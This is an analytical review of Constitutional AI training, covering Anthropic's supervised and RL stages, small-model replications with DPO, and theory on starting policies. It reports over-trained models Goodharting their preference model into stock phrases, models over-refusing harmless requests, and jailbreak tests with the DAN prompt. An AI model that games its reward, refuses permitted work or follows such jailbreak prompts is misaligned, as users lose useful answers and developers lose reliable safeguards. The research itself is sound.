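Bai and colleagues plot helpfulness and harmlessness Elo against the number of sequences used in reinforcement learning. These plots are the closest they come to showing that the supervised stage shortens reinforcement learning. RL-CAI, which is trained from SL-CAI, begins at zero. The RLHF models begin lower because they are trained from a pre-trained model, which is worse than SL-CAI on both measures. RL-CAI also ends far higher than the RLHF models on harmlessness.

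The head start is real. Whether it made the later training faster or better is another matter, since RL-CAI also had a different reward. Setting out the possible combinations makes the problem plain:

| Starting policy | Reward with human labels for harm | Reward with AI labels for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | HH RLHF | Not run |
| SL-CAI | Not run | RL-CAI |

RL-CAI's 120-point lead in harmlessness could come entirely from the AI labels, which were based on written principles and did not favor canned refusals as the human data did. It could also come from starting RL with a model fine-tuned on revisions, or from a combination of the two, if the AI labels only work well for a policy that already gives reasoned refusals. Either of the missing runs would have narrowed down the possible causes.

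Another difference is that RL-CAI's preference model learned about harm from SL-CAI's own responses, while the HH model's learned from responses by older models. A better fit between reward and policy could speed up training even if the starting policy itself had no advantage.

The plots' horizontal axis also counts only reinforcement learning sequences, so it leaves out the compute used in the supervised stage. For each red-team prompt, the helpful-only model wrote one draft, four critiques and four revisions, about 1.65 million pieces of text in all. The plain helpful answers bring the total to about 1.9 million. If all the revisions were used, the supervised stage also included fine-tuning on roughly a million sequences. By comparison, the entire pool of prompts for reinforcement learning contained about 1.28 million. Generating text takes less compute than training on it, and the revisions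 can be reused for many later runs, so the supervised stage may still save money.

The RLHF runs provide some evidence that a pre-trained model is a workable starting policy. The HH model started from one and finished only about 10 points behind RL-CAI in helpfulness, which is within the noise. It also learned to avoid harm, though largely by refusing. In their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues point out that a flat refusal is easy to learn, since the model only has to recognize a harmful request. A reasoned refusal is harder to produce, and a policy may be less likely to generate one by chance. If the supervised stage helps, it should help most with answers like that.

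Anthropic's earlier supervised start, context distillation, brought little benefit compared with reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence about SL-CAI because of how the training was done. The researchers put a long prompt of exemplary conversations in front of ordinary text, half of it from the pre-training data and half from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They recorded the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each position and trained models to reproduce them without the prompt. The largest model was learning to match its own predictions with the prompt, and its loss soon became very small. The learning rate started at a tenth of the one used for SL-CAI and declined to zero during training.

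Context distillation changed the model only a little, about as much as a good prompt would have. The remark about little benefit is about how much the models improved overall, not how many training steps they needed. Anthropic had also improved its pre-trained models in the meantime, and that alone may have made light supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning less useful.

### What reinforcement learning added

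RL-CAI scored about 120 Elo points higher than SL-CAI on harmlessness and 110 higher on helpfulness, so workers would prefer its replies about two times out of three on either measure. The version of RL-CAI with chain-of-thought seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without it.

Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo on the method calls the result a Pareto improvement over standard RLHF, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. This is fair in comparison with the HH model, although the advantage in helpfulness is too small to matter much. The claim does not hold against the helpful-only model, which remained the most helpful of all. It also does not hold for SL-CAI, which was less helpful than the HH model and at best equally harmless, so the improvement depended on the second stage of training.

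Answers to the grocery-theft question illustrate the change in style. The first revision of the draft, the kind of answer SL-CAI was trained on, advises against theft and mentions assistance programs and food banks in two sentences. RL-CAI's five-sentence answer condemns stealing as a serious disregard for other people's rights, suggests assistance programs, a job or help from loved ones, and tells the user that the model cares about their wellbeing and is there to support them. The HH model's answer is "I'm sorry. I won't respond".

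Bai and colleagues found that this warmth became formulaic in over-trained RL-CAI models, which used stock phrases in their responses to most red-team prompts. Asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, one model said they never can, offered to listen, and closed with "You are valid, valued, and cared for." Other answers were too harsh on the user. The researchers describe this as Goodharting, which means optimizing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. If a preference model slightly favors kind words and firm condemnation, enough optimization against it will produce both in every answer.

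Anthropic had seen the same problem when training with human labels. Earlier in the RLHF project described by Bai and colleagues, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

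For RL-CAI, the researchers changed the labels instead. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and drew from 16 principles rather than using just one. They also kept the feedback model's probabilities as labels, which worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. The chain-of-thought version needed a further change, because a model that has just written out reasoning for one response gives it a probability close to 1. The researchers limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

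A label of 99% teaches the preference model to score one response about 4.6 points higher than the other, while a label of 60% teaches a difference of only 0.4 points, or about 70 Elo. The limit therefore keeps the order of the two responses but greatly reduces the extra reward for an extreme answer. Without it, RL-CAI learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues judged most of these remedies by reading samples, so the effect of each one is uncertain.

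The finished model still used some of the formulaic wording. Of the 16 printed answers from the chain-of-thought version, four contain the words "I'm here to support you". One of them responds to the question "Can you trust Asians?" It calls the implied stereotypes incredibly offensive, recommends therapy, and urges the user to become an equal opportunity employer, although the user had not mentioned employing anyone.

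## Replications on small open models

Outside researchers have repeated both stages of Constitutional AI on small open-weight models. Most have 7 to 12 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for the largest model in Anthropic's original experiments. The replications are modest, and several are blog posts or course projects, but two scored the model between the stages, which shows what fine-tuning on revised responses does before any further training.

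All of them changed the second stage. Instead of reinforcement learning they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of paired responses. With $y_w$ the preferred response to a prompt $x$ and $y_\ell$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_\ell \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\ell \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

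Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the supervised stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's rises compared with the same ratio under the frozen copy.

DPO takes little compute because it needs no separate preference model. It also doesn't sample new responses during training, so the model never has to find a good one by itself. These replications can therefore show how the supervised stage changes behavior, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it shortens reinforcement learning.

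### Scores taken between the two stages

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes an early recipe in which Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote a draft, a critique and a revision for red-team prompts from Anthropic's public data, using Anthropic's published principles. The model followed instructions well and rarely refused. Its revisions sometimes opened with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", so the team added worked examples to the prompt to discourage them.

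This produced about 42,600 examples, half for the supervised stage and half for DPO. In the DPO half, the team treated the revision as the preferred response and the draft as the rejected one, without having a judge compare them.

The team then fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, together with varying amounts of the revisions. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, for which a strong language model rates the answers from 1 to 10. The model trained on UltraChat alone scored about 6.25. Adding 15% of the revisions raised this to about 6.38, and the score kept rising as the team added more. (The post puts that 15% at 32,000 examples, but the supervised half contains only 21,300, so 3,200 is probably what the team meant.)

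A rise of 0.13 is small compared with the standard error, which is about 0.2 for an average of 160 ratings if single ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The upward trend over several mixtures is better evidence than any one step, but in March 2024 a user complained on the issue tracker for Hugging Face's training code that the constitutional models did not reach the reported scores. The safest conclusion seems to be that the revisions did no visible damage to helpfulness.

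To test safety, the team tried ten red-team prompts from outside the training data. The supervised model avoided harmful content on all ten, but on only five when the team added DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a jailbreak prompt that instructs the model to play a character without rules. DPO changed neither number. A baseline given supervised training and DPO without the constitutional data avoided harmful content on five prompts without the jailbreak and one with it.

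Ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate. A model that gives a harmful answer a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about once in 18 attempts, and a score of five out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. So the matching scores don't show that DPO had no effect. The choice of pairs may also have limited its effect, because a model fine-tuned on revisions seldom writes anything like the original drafts, and making those drafts even less likely hardly changes its answers.

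In a second experiment, Hugging Face rewrote two principles so that the revisions would refuse bad requests with sarcasm and humor, in the style of xAI's chatbot Grok. This time DPO seemed to help. Over the ten prompts in four settings (plain, with a safety instruction, with DAN, and with both), the supervised model avoided harm 34 times out of 40 and the DPO model 39 times. The team still recommended the supervised model, because the DPO model had become too snarky. Not all the revisions were safe. One, a folksy answer about stealing from a convenience store, says that night is better because fewer people are around, before it suggests a legal way to make money.

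A smaller replication, also a course project, applied much the same method to a model already trained as an assistant. It fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, the kind of model Hugging Face had used only to generate training data, on 3,000 revisions and 800 UltraChat conversations. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.62 to 5.58. DPO on another 3,000 pairs of drafts and revisions, plus 800 general preference pairs, then raised the score to 6.01.

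The supervised stage lowered scores most in the humanities (from 8.8 to 7.05) and roleplay (from 7.9 to 6.25). Coding and reasoning each lost only a quarter of a point. Each category has just ten questions, but the pattern is plausible because training on thousands of short moral corrections is likely to change style first, and style and thoroughness matter more in an essay than in a calculation.

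The same fine-tuning made the model safer. On Hugging Face's ten prompts, the original assistant avoided harm six times, the supervised model nine times and the DPO model ten times. With the jailbreak, they avoided harm two, ten and ten times, respectively. The supervised model's only failure was a borderline answer about how people hack wifi.

The project's author labeled these answers by hand after failing to get reliable labels from Anthropic's Claude models. Even the stronger of the two Claude judges missed some answers that opened with a warning and then gave the dangerous information. These errors matter because some small models write revisions of this kind.

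The project also includes a real example of a randomly drawn principle that didn't fit the prompt. The assistant had described how to steal an iPhone from a shop, and then received the principle about misogyny. In its critique, it sensibly said that any gender bias was far-fetched, and its revision kept almost every step of the theft plan.

To avoid such cases, a second version of the project matched the principle to the draft and discarded the roughly 60% of drafts in which the model found nothing wrong. Under the jailbreak, its supervised model avoided harm on only five prompts, down from ten. It had only about 1,200 revisions to learn from, so losing data may have hurt more than matching the principles helped. A third version kept the drafts that the second had discarded and revised them under random principles, and its supervised model avoided harm on nine prompts.

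In both replications, most of the safety gain was already present after the supervised stage. This differs from Anthropic's result, where reinforcement learning added about 120 Elo points of harmlessness. Part of the difference may be due to a ceiling effect, since a model that already passes all ten prompts can't improve on them.

### Scores taken only after preference training

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, first trained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, using Alpaca-GPT4, a set of answers written by GPT-4. This model wrote drafts, critiques and revisions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revised responses. The fine-tuned model then answered each red-team prompt twice, GPT-4o chose the less harmful response, and Zhang ran DPO on about 5,000 of these pairs. This second stage is closer to Anthropic's than Hugging Face's is, because the fine-tuned model wrote both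 responses in each pair.

On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. The paper's abstract mistakenly attributes this result to MT-Bench. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Both comparisons are between the initial instruction-tuned model and the model after DPO, so neither shows how much of the change came from the supervised stage.

More than four fifths of the drop in MT-Bench score came from the follow-up questions, where scores fell from 5.28 to 4.28. Scores on the opening questions fell only from 6.84 to 6.63.

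One of the printed examples suggests that DPO contributed to the loss. A user asks about the most effective bank robbers who got away with it. In one response, the model declines because the answer would take "an immense amount of research". In the other, it explains that bank robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o chose the first. The principle it had to apply covered toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, so a poor excuse did not count against a response. If many pairs were like this one, DPO trained the model to be evasive.

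Bevan (2024), in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, used a larger model, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, and eight languages. The red-team prompts were labeled by type of harm, and Bevan inserted these labels into Anthropic's critique and revision requests so that every principle fitted its prompt. A version of Mistral NeMo with its refusals suppressed wrote the responses. Bevan then trained the base model on a mixture with 15% safety data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

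GPT-4o judged the answers to 600 new red-team prompts and rated 31% of the baseline's answers harmful, compared with 25% after training on critiqued revisions and 14% after training on revisions written without a critique. It also rated 25% of the answers from Mistral's own safety-trained version harmful. Bevan also trained supervised-only models but gives no scores for them. The baseline had no DPO, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the constitutional data from that of an extra training stage.

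The advantage of skipping the critique is surprising because Bai and colleagues had found that critiques helped small models write more harmless revisions. Bevan suspects that poor data quality is the cause. Even with worked examples in the prompt, many revisions contained commentary such as "Sure, here's the revised response:". This was much more common in revisions that followed a critique, and a pattern-matching filter removed only some of the commentary.

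*Beyond Preferences* compares two copies of the base Mistral 7B, each trained with a different constitution. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on revised answers to 2,000 red-team prompts and then applied DPO. The first copy's principles came partly from people's statements about how AI should behave, and include avoiding harmful information and upholding ethical standards. The second copy's principles came only from annotators' choices between answers, and are almost all about clarity and detail. On 100 red-team prompts, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the first model's answers and 37% of the second's.

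The model trained with a constitution about good style often gave dangerous suggestions, even though the revision template called for refusals. Both models answered about 62% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Only the finished models have scores, so it is unknown how much the supervised stage contributed to these results.

| Study | Model before the supervised stage | Revisions in its data | Measure | Baseline | Supervised stage only | After DPO |
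|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mistral 7B, base | Probably under 10% | MT-Bench | 6.25 | 6.38 | No clear loss |
| Hugging Face | Same | Same | Harm avoided, plain / jailbreak | 5 / 1 of 10 | 10 / 5 of 10 | 10 / 5 of 10 |
| Course project | Mistral 7B, Instruct | 79% | MT-Bench | 6.62 | 5.58 | 6.01 |
| Course project | Same | Same | Harm avoided, plain / jailbreak | 6 / 2 of 10 | 9 / 10 of 10 | 10 / 10 of 10 |
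| Zhang | Llama 3-8B, instruction-tuned | 100% | MT-Bench | 6.05 | – | 5.46 |
| Zhang | Same | Same | Attack success | 71% | – | 42% |
| Bevan | Mistral NeMo 12B, base | 15% | Harmful answers | 31% | – | 25% with critiques, 14% without |
| *Beyond Preferences* | Mistral 7B, base | 100% | Harmful suggestions | – | – | 11% or 37%, depending on constitution |

MT-Bench scores from different rows are not comparable, because the studies used different judges. Hugging Face's safety baseline had already gone through DPO.

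### Why helpfulness rose in one study and fell in two others

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the baselines. Hugging Face started with a base model that had not been trained as an assistant, and made its baseline by fine-tuning that model on UltraChat. The revisions came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was probably a better assistant than the baseline. Training on them would therefore have improved the model as an assistant in general, whatever it taught about harm. Hugging Face gives much the same explanation for the higher scores.

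The course project started with a model that already had those habits. Its revisions added nothing new about being a good assistant, and training on them partly overwrote Mistral's earlier training. Zhang's baseline had learned from GPT-4's answers, and the next stage trained it on lower-quality text from an 8-billion-parameter model.

The share of helpful data differs too. If Hugging Face used the common version of UltraChat, which has about 200,000 conversations, even the full set of revisions made up less than 10% of the training data. In the course project, revisions made up 79%, and Zhang doesn't mention mixing in any helpful data.

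The share of helpful conversations can't be the whole explanation, however. When the course project discarded 60% of its revisions, that share rose from 21% to 40%, but the MT-Bench score was slightly lower, at 5.35. The number of helpful conversations stayed at 800, which may be too few. To separate the two causes, a study would need to train both a base model and a finished assistant on the same revisions, in the same proportion.

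Hugging Face's UltraChat-only model is close to the imitation control that Anthropic did not train, and adding revisions to its training caused no measurable loss. Anthropic's experiments also left open how much a developer can lose by fine-tuning an already helpful model on revisions. In the course project, the loss was about one MT-Bench point. Anthropic's procedure was closer to Hugging Face's because it fine-tuned a pre-trained model on text from a more capable assistant, but revisions made up a much larger part of Anthropic's data.

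*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a similar partial recovery after DPO in safety training in Hausa. After supervised fine-tuning on the study's smaller dataset, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests. DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request. The researchers concluded that the model had learned how to refuse during supervised fine-tuning and when to refuse during DPO. In the course project, the 800 general preference pairs probably also helped the recovery by giving the model fresh practice on ordinary requests.

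### From repeated emojis to endless goodbyes

Zhang's final model sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly inviting further questions and wishing the user a great day. Zhang calls this "model collapse", a term for the decline of models trained on model-written text.

Zhang traced the problem to the supervised data. The 8-billion-parameter model had ended many of its revisions with the same emoji repeated several times, and fine-tuning trained it to predict every token of those revisions. In a row of ten identical emojis, a model can predict nine just by copying the previous one, so copying is easy to learn.

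Repetition reinforces itself as the model generates text, because each repeat lengthens the pattern in the model's context. If the model repeats its closing line with a fixed probability $p$ each time it reaches the end, the expected number of further repetitions is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 for $p = 0.5$ and 19 for $p = 0.95$. According to Zhang, the repetition spread from emojis to whole sentences.

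The loops could then enter the second stage, because the supervised model wrote the response pairs for DPO. GPT-4o judged those pairs on harm, so a repeated goodbye would not count against a response. If both responses in a pair ended in a loop, DPO raised the probability of a looping response whichever one GPT-4o picked.

This account is plausible, but the first paper didn't test it by training on revisions without the emojis. It also reports the loops only for the final model, so they may have been absent or rare after the supervised stage. Or the model may never have properly learned to produce the marker that ends a response, which would also make it run on. Either way, the loops may explain the poor scores on MT-Bench's follow-up questions, since the model answers those with its first answer still in its context.

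*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* (Zhang, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to clean the revisions before fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini reduced repeated sentences to one copy and removed emojis, stray foreign characters, and unfinished sentences. Zhang instructed it not to add content or make a response more or less compliant. Zhang also cleaned the response pairs that the supervised model wrote for DPO the same way, so that any remaining loops wouldn't pass into the second stage.

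Training went smoothly. The supervised loss fell from 2.06 to 1.73 without a late jump. During DPO, the share of pairs on which the model favored the preferred response rose from 32% to 68%. The margin, the difference inside the parentheses of the DPO loss, grew from 0.020 to 0.377. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.377 means the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one had typically grown about 43-fold since the start of DPO. Entropy, a measure of variety in the model's predictions, showed no sign of collapse, falling only from 1.199 to 1.136.

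These curves are weak evidence for Zhang's view that the collapse is gone. The loss, margin and accuracy all measure how the model rates text it is given, but looping happens when the model writes. A model could rate clean responses correctly and still fail to end its own. Zhang also notes that the new curves match the "healthy portion" of those from the first study, whose model did end up looping. There was no matching run on uncleaned data.

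Two other projects show how far training curves and behavior can diverge. The developers of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model report in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) that one DPO run reached near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs, while the answers that the model actually wrote did not change at all. In *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, DPO on 42 pairs of drafts and revisions brought a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 80–100% accuracy. Its attack success rate went from 88.75% to 87.92%, which amounts to two fewer harmful answers out of 240. (That project's supervised stage used six human-written answers and no revisions, so it doesn't test fine-tuning on revisions.)

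When the follow-up appeared, Zhang had written the tests that would settle the question but had not yet run them on the cleaned models. They include MT-Bench, an attack test, and a count of responses that end by repeating something from earlier in the response.

### The claimed threshold of 50 billion parameters

In the 2026 revision of *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) make a much more general claim about small models. They write that below a critical size, typically about 50 billion parameters, revision often makes a response less coherent even when it satisfies the constitution, and that the model then learns to repeat safety language without understanding it. They attribute this to "empirical scaling laws" but cite no study and give no data.

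They express the loss of coherence as

$$P_{\text{SFT}}(y) \gg P_{\text{SFT}}(f_{\text{rev}}(y))$$

where $y$ is the draft, $f_{\text{rev}}(y)$ is its revision, and $P_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to each. But this inequality doesn't measure coherence. A model that usually complies with harmful requests will find a well-written refusal improbable, and a developer trains on revisions precisely to change that. The inequality could hold for an excellent revision and fail for a garbled one.

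The replications don't fit a threshold at 50 billion parameters either. All of the models in the table are far smaller. Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter model became safer with no measurable loss of helpfulness, and Bevan's 12-billion-parameter model gave less than half as many harmful answers as its baseline. The constitutional loop also removed most of the harmful answers when Delage and colleagues ran it on Mistral 7B and Qwen 30B. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it is debatable which number to treat as its size.

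The claim is partly true, since small models do write noisier revisions, as the emojis, leftover commentary and iPhone example show. But these defects are specific, and cleaning or better prompts can remove many of them. Chacón Menke and Tan also found that models of similar size differ a great deal.

Zhang makes a similar argument about size, calling self-improvement an "emergent property" that small models lack. But Zhang tested only one size, which can't show where an ability emerges. The comparison with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model also changes both the model that writes the revisions and the model trained on them. The larger model may be better at ignoring repeated emojis in its training data, as Zhang suggests, or its revisions may never have contained them.

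Finding a size threshold would require running the loop on several sizes of one model family, with the same prompts, and having people rate the drafts and revisions for coherence as well as harm. Fine-tuning a small model on a large model's revisions, and a large model on a small model's, would then show whether failures come from the revisions or from the model trained on them. None of these replications ran either experiment. The figure of 50 billion parameters may reflect the size of the model Anthropic happened to use in 2022 more than any measured change in behavior.

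## Why the starting policy should matter for reinforcement learning

The replications on small models do not settle whether fine-tuning on revisions shortens reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues argued that it should, because the supervised stage gets the model "on-distribution" before reinforcement learning begins. Later theory, mostly developed for other tasks, can be used to check that argument step by step.

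### What a policy can find by sampling

Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers to some red-team prompt are harmless, that a harmless answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer 0, and that each reinforcement learning update uses eight samples. The chance that at least one of the eight is harmless is $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. The rest of the time all eight rewards are 0, and the update has nothing to prefer. If 30% of the answers are harmless, the chance is 94%. (Both percentages are only for illustration.)

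Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the dataset supplies the answer. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the updates of both methods in one form, which, leaving out an adjustment for length, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,c(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The gradient on the right is the change in the model's weights that makes answer $y$ more likely, and $c$ is how strongly that change is applied. In supervised fine-tuning, $y$ comes from the dataset and $c$ is always 1. In reinforcement learning, $y$ comes from the policy and $c$ depends on the reward. An answer that the policy gives 1% of the time therefore has a weight of only 1% in the average.

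A policy with two possible answers, one harmless and one harmful, shows how much the starting point matters. Let $p$ be the probability of the harmless answer, and let training adjust the log-odds directly. A supervised step on the harmless answer then raises the log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, while an average reinforcement learning step raises them in proportion to $p(1-p)$. The reinforcement learning step is therefore 100 times smaller at $p = 1\%$, but only about three times smaller at $p = 30\%$.

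In a calculation that adds up many small steps, reinforcement learning needs about 133 units of training to go from 1% to 95% harmless, and 105 of those are needed to reach 30%. Supervised fine-tuning gets from 1% to 30% in about 4 units, which would cut the total to about 33. The exact saving means little because the calculation assumes equal step sizes and perfectly averaged updates, but it makes sense to put the supervised stage first because reinforcement learning is slowest at the start.

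Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For rewards between −1 and 1, the average update for a prompt $x$ has a size of at most

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the average reward, $L$ is the length of the answer, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. If nearly all the answers earn the same reward, the update is close to zero, even when that reward is very low. With the 0/1 reward, $\sigma$ is 0.10 for the 1% policy and 0.46 for the 30% policy.

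Common optimizers rescale the total update for a batch, but prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute little to it, because prompts with more varied rewards dominate the total. Razin and colleagues expect this problem when training is meant to reverse something a model already does. Teaching a compliant model to decline requests fits that description. In their experiments, a brief supervised phase largely removed the problem.

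Exploration is easier than a single prompt would suggest. Anthropic's pool for reinforcement learning contained about 674,000 red-team prompts, so even a policy that answers harmlessly 1% of the time would write about 6,700 harmless answers in a single pass. What it learns from them can carry over to similar prompts. The policy can also learn first from requests it already declines fairly often, then carry that over to other requests.

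### How far the policy has to move

With $\beta$ as the price of moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the KL-penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The policy that maximizes it, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) sets out, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

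where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this back turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it costs nothing exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. An answer with zero prior probability stays at zero however high its reward, and two answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequency. If the preference model scores a curt refusal and a reasoned one equally, the optimal policy keeps the supervised stage's mix of the two.

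With the 0/1 reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of a harmless answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 for $\beta = 0.2$. Under the same reward and penalty, a policy that starts at 1% harmless answers therefore ends at 60%, while one that starts at 30% ends at 98.5%.

The distance to a fixed target differs too. Moving from a harmless share of $p_0$ to 95% requires a KL divergence of at least

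$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{p_0} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{1-p_0}$$

That is at least 4.2 nats from the 1% start and at least 1.0 from the 30% start. A policy achieves these minimums by changing only how often its answers are harmless. At $\beta = 0.2$, the resulting penalty is 0.84 points from the 1% start and 0.19 from the 30% start, while the reward can't exceed 1.

This argument hardly applies to Anthropic's runs, which used a penalty constant of 0.001. With that constant, a one-point lead in preference score multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1000}$, so the optimum is essentially 100% harmless from either starting policy. The penalty for the extra 3.2 nats is only about 0.003 points.

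In Anthropic's earlier RLHF runs, the preference score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. This pattern suggests that it helps to start from a policy that already scores higher, although KL divergence doesn't measure training time.

### Coverage of good answers

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give the exploration argument a precise form. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the optimum raises the probability of any answer:

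$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

They proved that an algorithm must sample at least $\min(C_{\text{cov}}, \exp(R/\beta))$ answers, up to constants, where $R$ is the range of the reward. The bound covers the worst case in a simple class of models, and it doesn't apply to algorithms that score a large share of all possible answers. The proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among bad ones. An algorithm can either search an exponentially large space of policies or keep sampling from the starting policy until it finds the good answer.

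With $\beta = 0.2$, the coefficient is 60 for the 1% policy and 3.3 for the 30% policy. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the first rises to 100 and the second stays at 3.3. The argument that a better starting policy helps with finding good answers therefore still holds when the KL penalty is negligible, but the distance argument mostly does not.

Foster and colleagues' bound is on computation. Some algorithms can work with few reward queries even from a poor starting policy, though methods that simply sample and learn, such as an online version of DPO, can need many queries and a lot of computation. The distinction between queries and computation matters less for Constitutional AI than for training with human judges, because a model supplies the reward and each score takes only computation.

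Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure coverage by how much of a good policy the model misses, where Foster and colleagues take the single worst ratio. For a good policy $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, their coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Chen and colleagues measure a model's coverage by the chance that an answer from a good policy is at least $N$ times less likely under the model, so a lower value means better coverage. They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to work. This method draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A policy that gives harmless answers 1% of the time needs 69 draws for an even chance of including one, while a policy that gives them 30% of the time needs two. For reinforcement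 learning, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Their theory also implies that if good answers are common in the training data and the model covers that data well, good answers can't be very rare in the model's outputs. Fine-tuning on mostly harmless revisions should therefore give SL-CAI good coverage of harmless answers.

### Rewards that give partial credit

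The 0/1 reward exaggerates the difficulty, because a real preference model gives graded scores. Among eight harmful answers, it may rate one with a warning slightly above one with full instructions. The policy can then start to improve before it has written any harmless answers.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much partial credit helps. In one task, models had to produce a particular movie quote. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that began with a 3.5% success rate reached 99.9%, one that began at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that began at zero stayed at zero. When the reward instead measured how closely an answer resembled the quote, the model that began at 0.5% reached nearly 50%.

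The effect was larger on a competition math problem that a 7-billion-parameter model initially solved 4% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised its success rate to 10%, while training with credit for intermediate steps instead raised it to 92%. When the researchers first trained the model away from the right answer, its success rate stayed at zero under both rewards, although it learned to earn some of the partial credit.

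These results show no common threshold, since starting at 3.5% was enough for the quote but starting at 4% was not enough for the math problem. Each run also trained and tested a model on the same quote or problem, which is very different from teaching it a general habit of declining. Harmlessness scores probably resemble partial credit more than a 0/1 reward, so a poor starting policy should slow reinforcement learning more often than it stops it.

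Graded scores can also draw the policy toward whichever high-scoring answer is easiest to reach, such as a canned refusal. If the starting policy already gives reasoned refusals often, it should be less likely to converge on canned ones.

### A preference model that knows the policy's answers

Bai and colleagues "suspect" that it helps if the starting policy, SL-CAI, writes the response pairs used to train the preference model on harmlessness. They did not compare these with pairs from another model.

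Using SL-CAI to write the response pairs probably gives the preference model a better mix to learn from. If a policy that answers harmlessly 1% of the time had written the 182,831 pairs, about 3,600 would have contrasted a harmless answer with a harmful one, and only 18 would have contained two harmless answers. At 30%, about 77,000 would have contrasted the two and 16,000 would have contained two harmless answers. A preference model needs the contrasting pairs to learn what to avoid, and the pairs with two harmless answers to learn what makes one refusal better than another. A developer could in principle get this benefit and still start reinforcement learning from another model.

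Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, come closest to testing the suspicion. They trained five reward models for one starting policy, a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the starting policy ranged from 0% to 100%, and the remaining pairs came from a public dataset. A strong existing reward model labeled every pair in place of human judges.

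| Measure | All pairs from the starting policy | No pairs from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the starting policy's answers | 66.0% | 58.7% |
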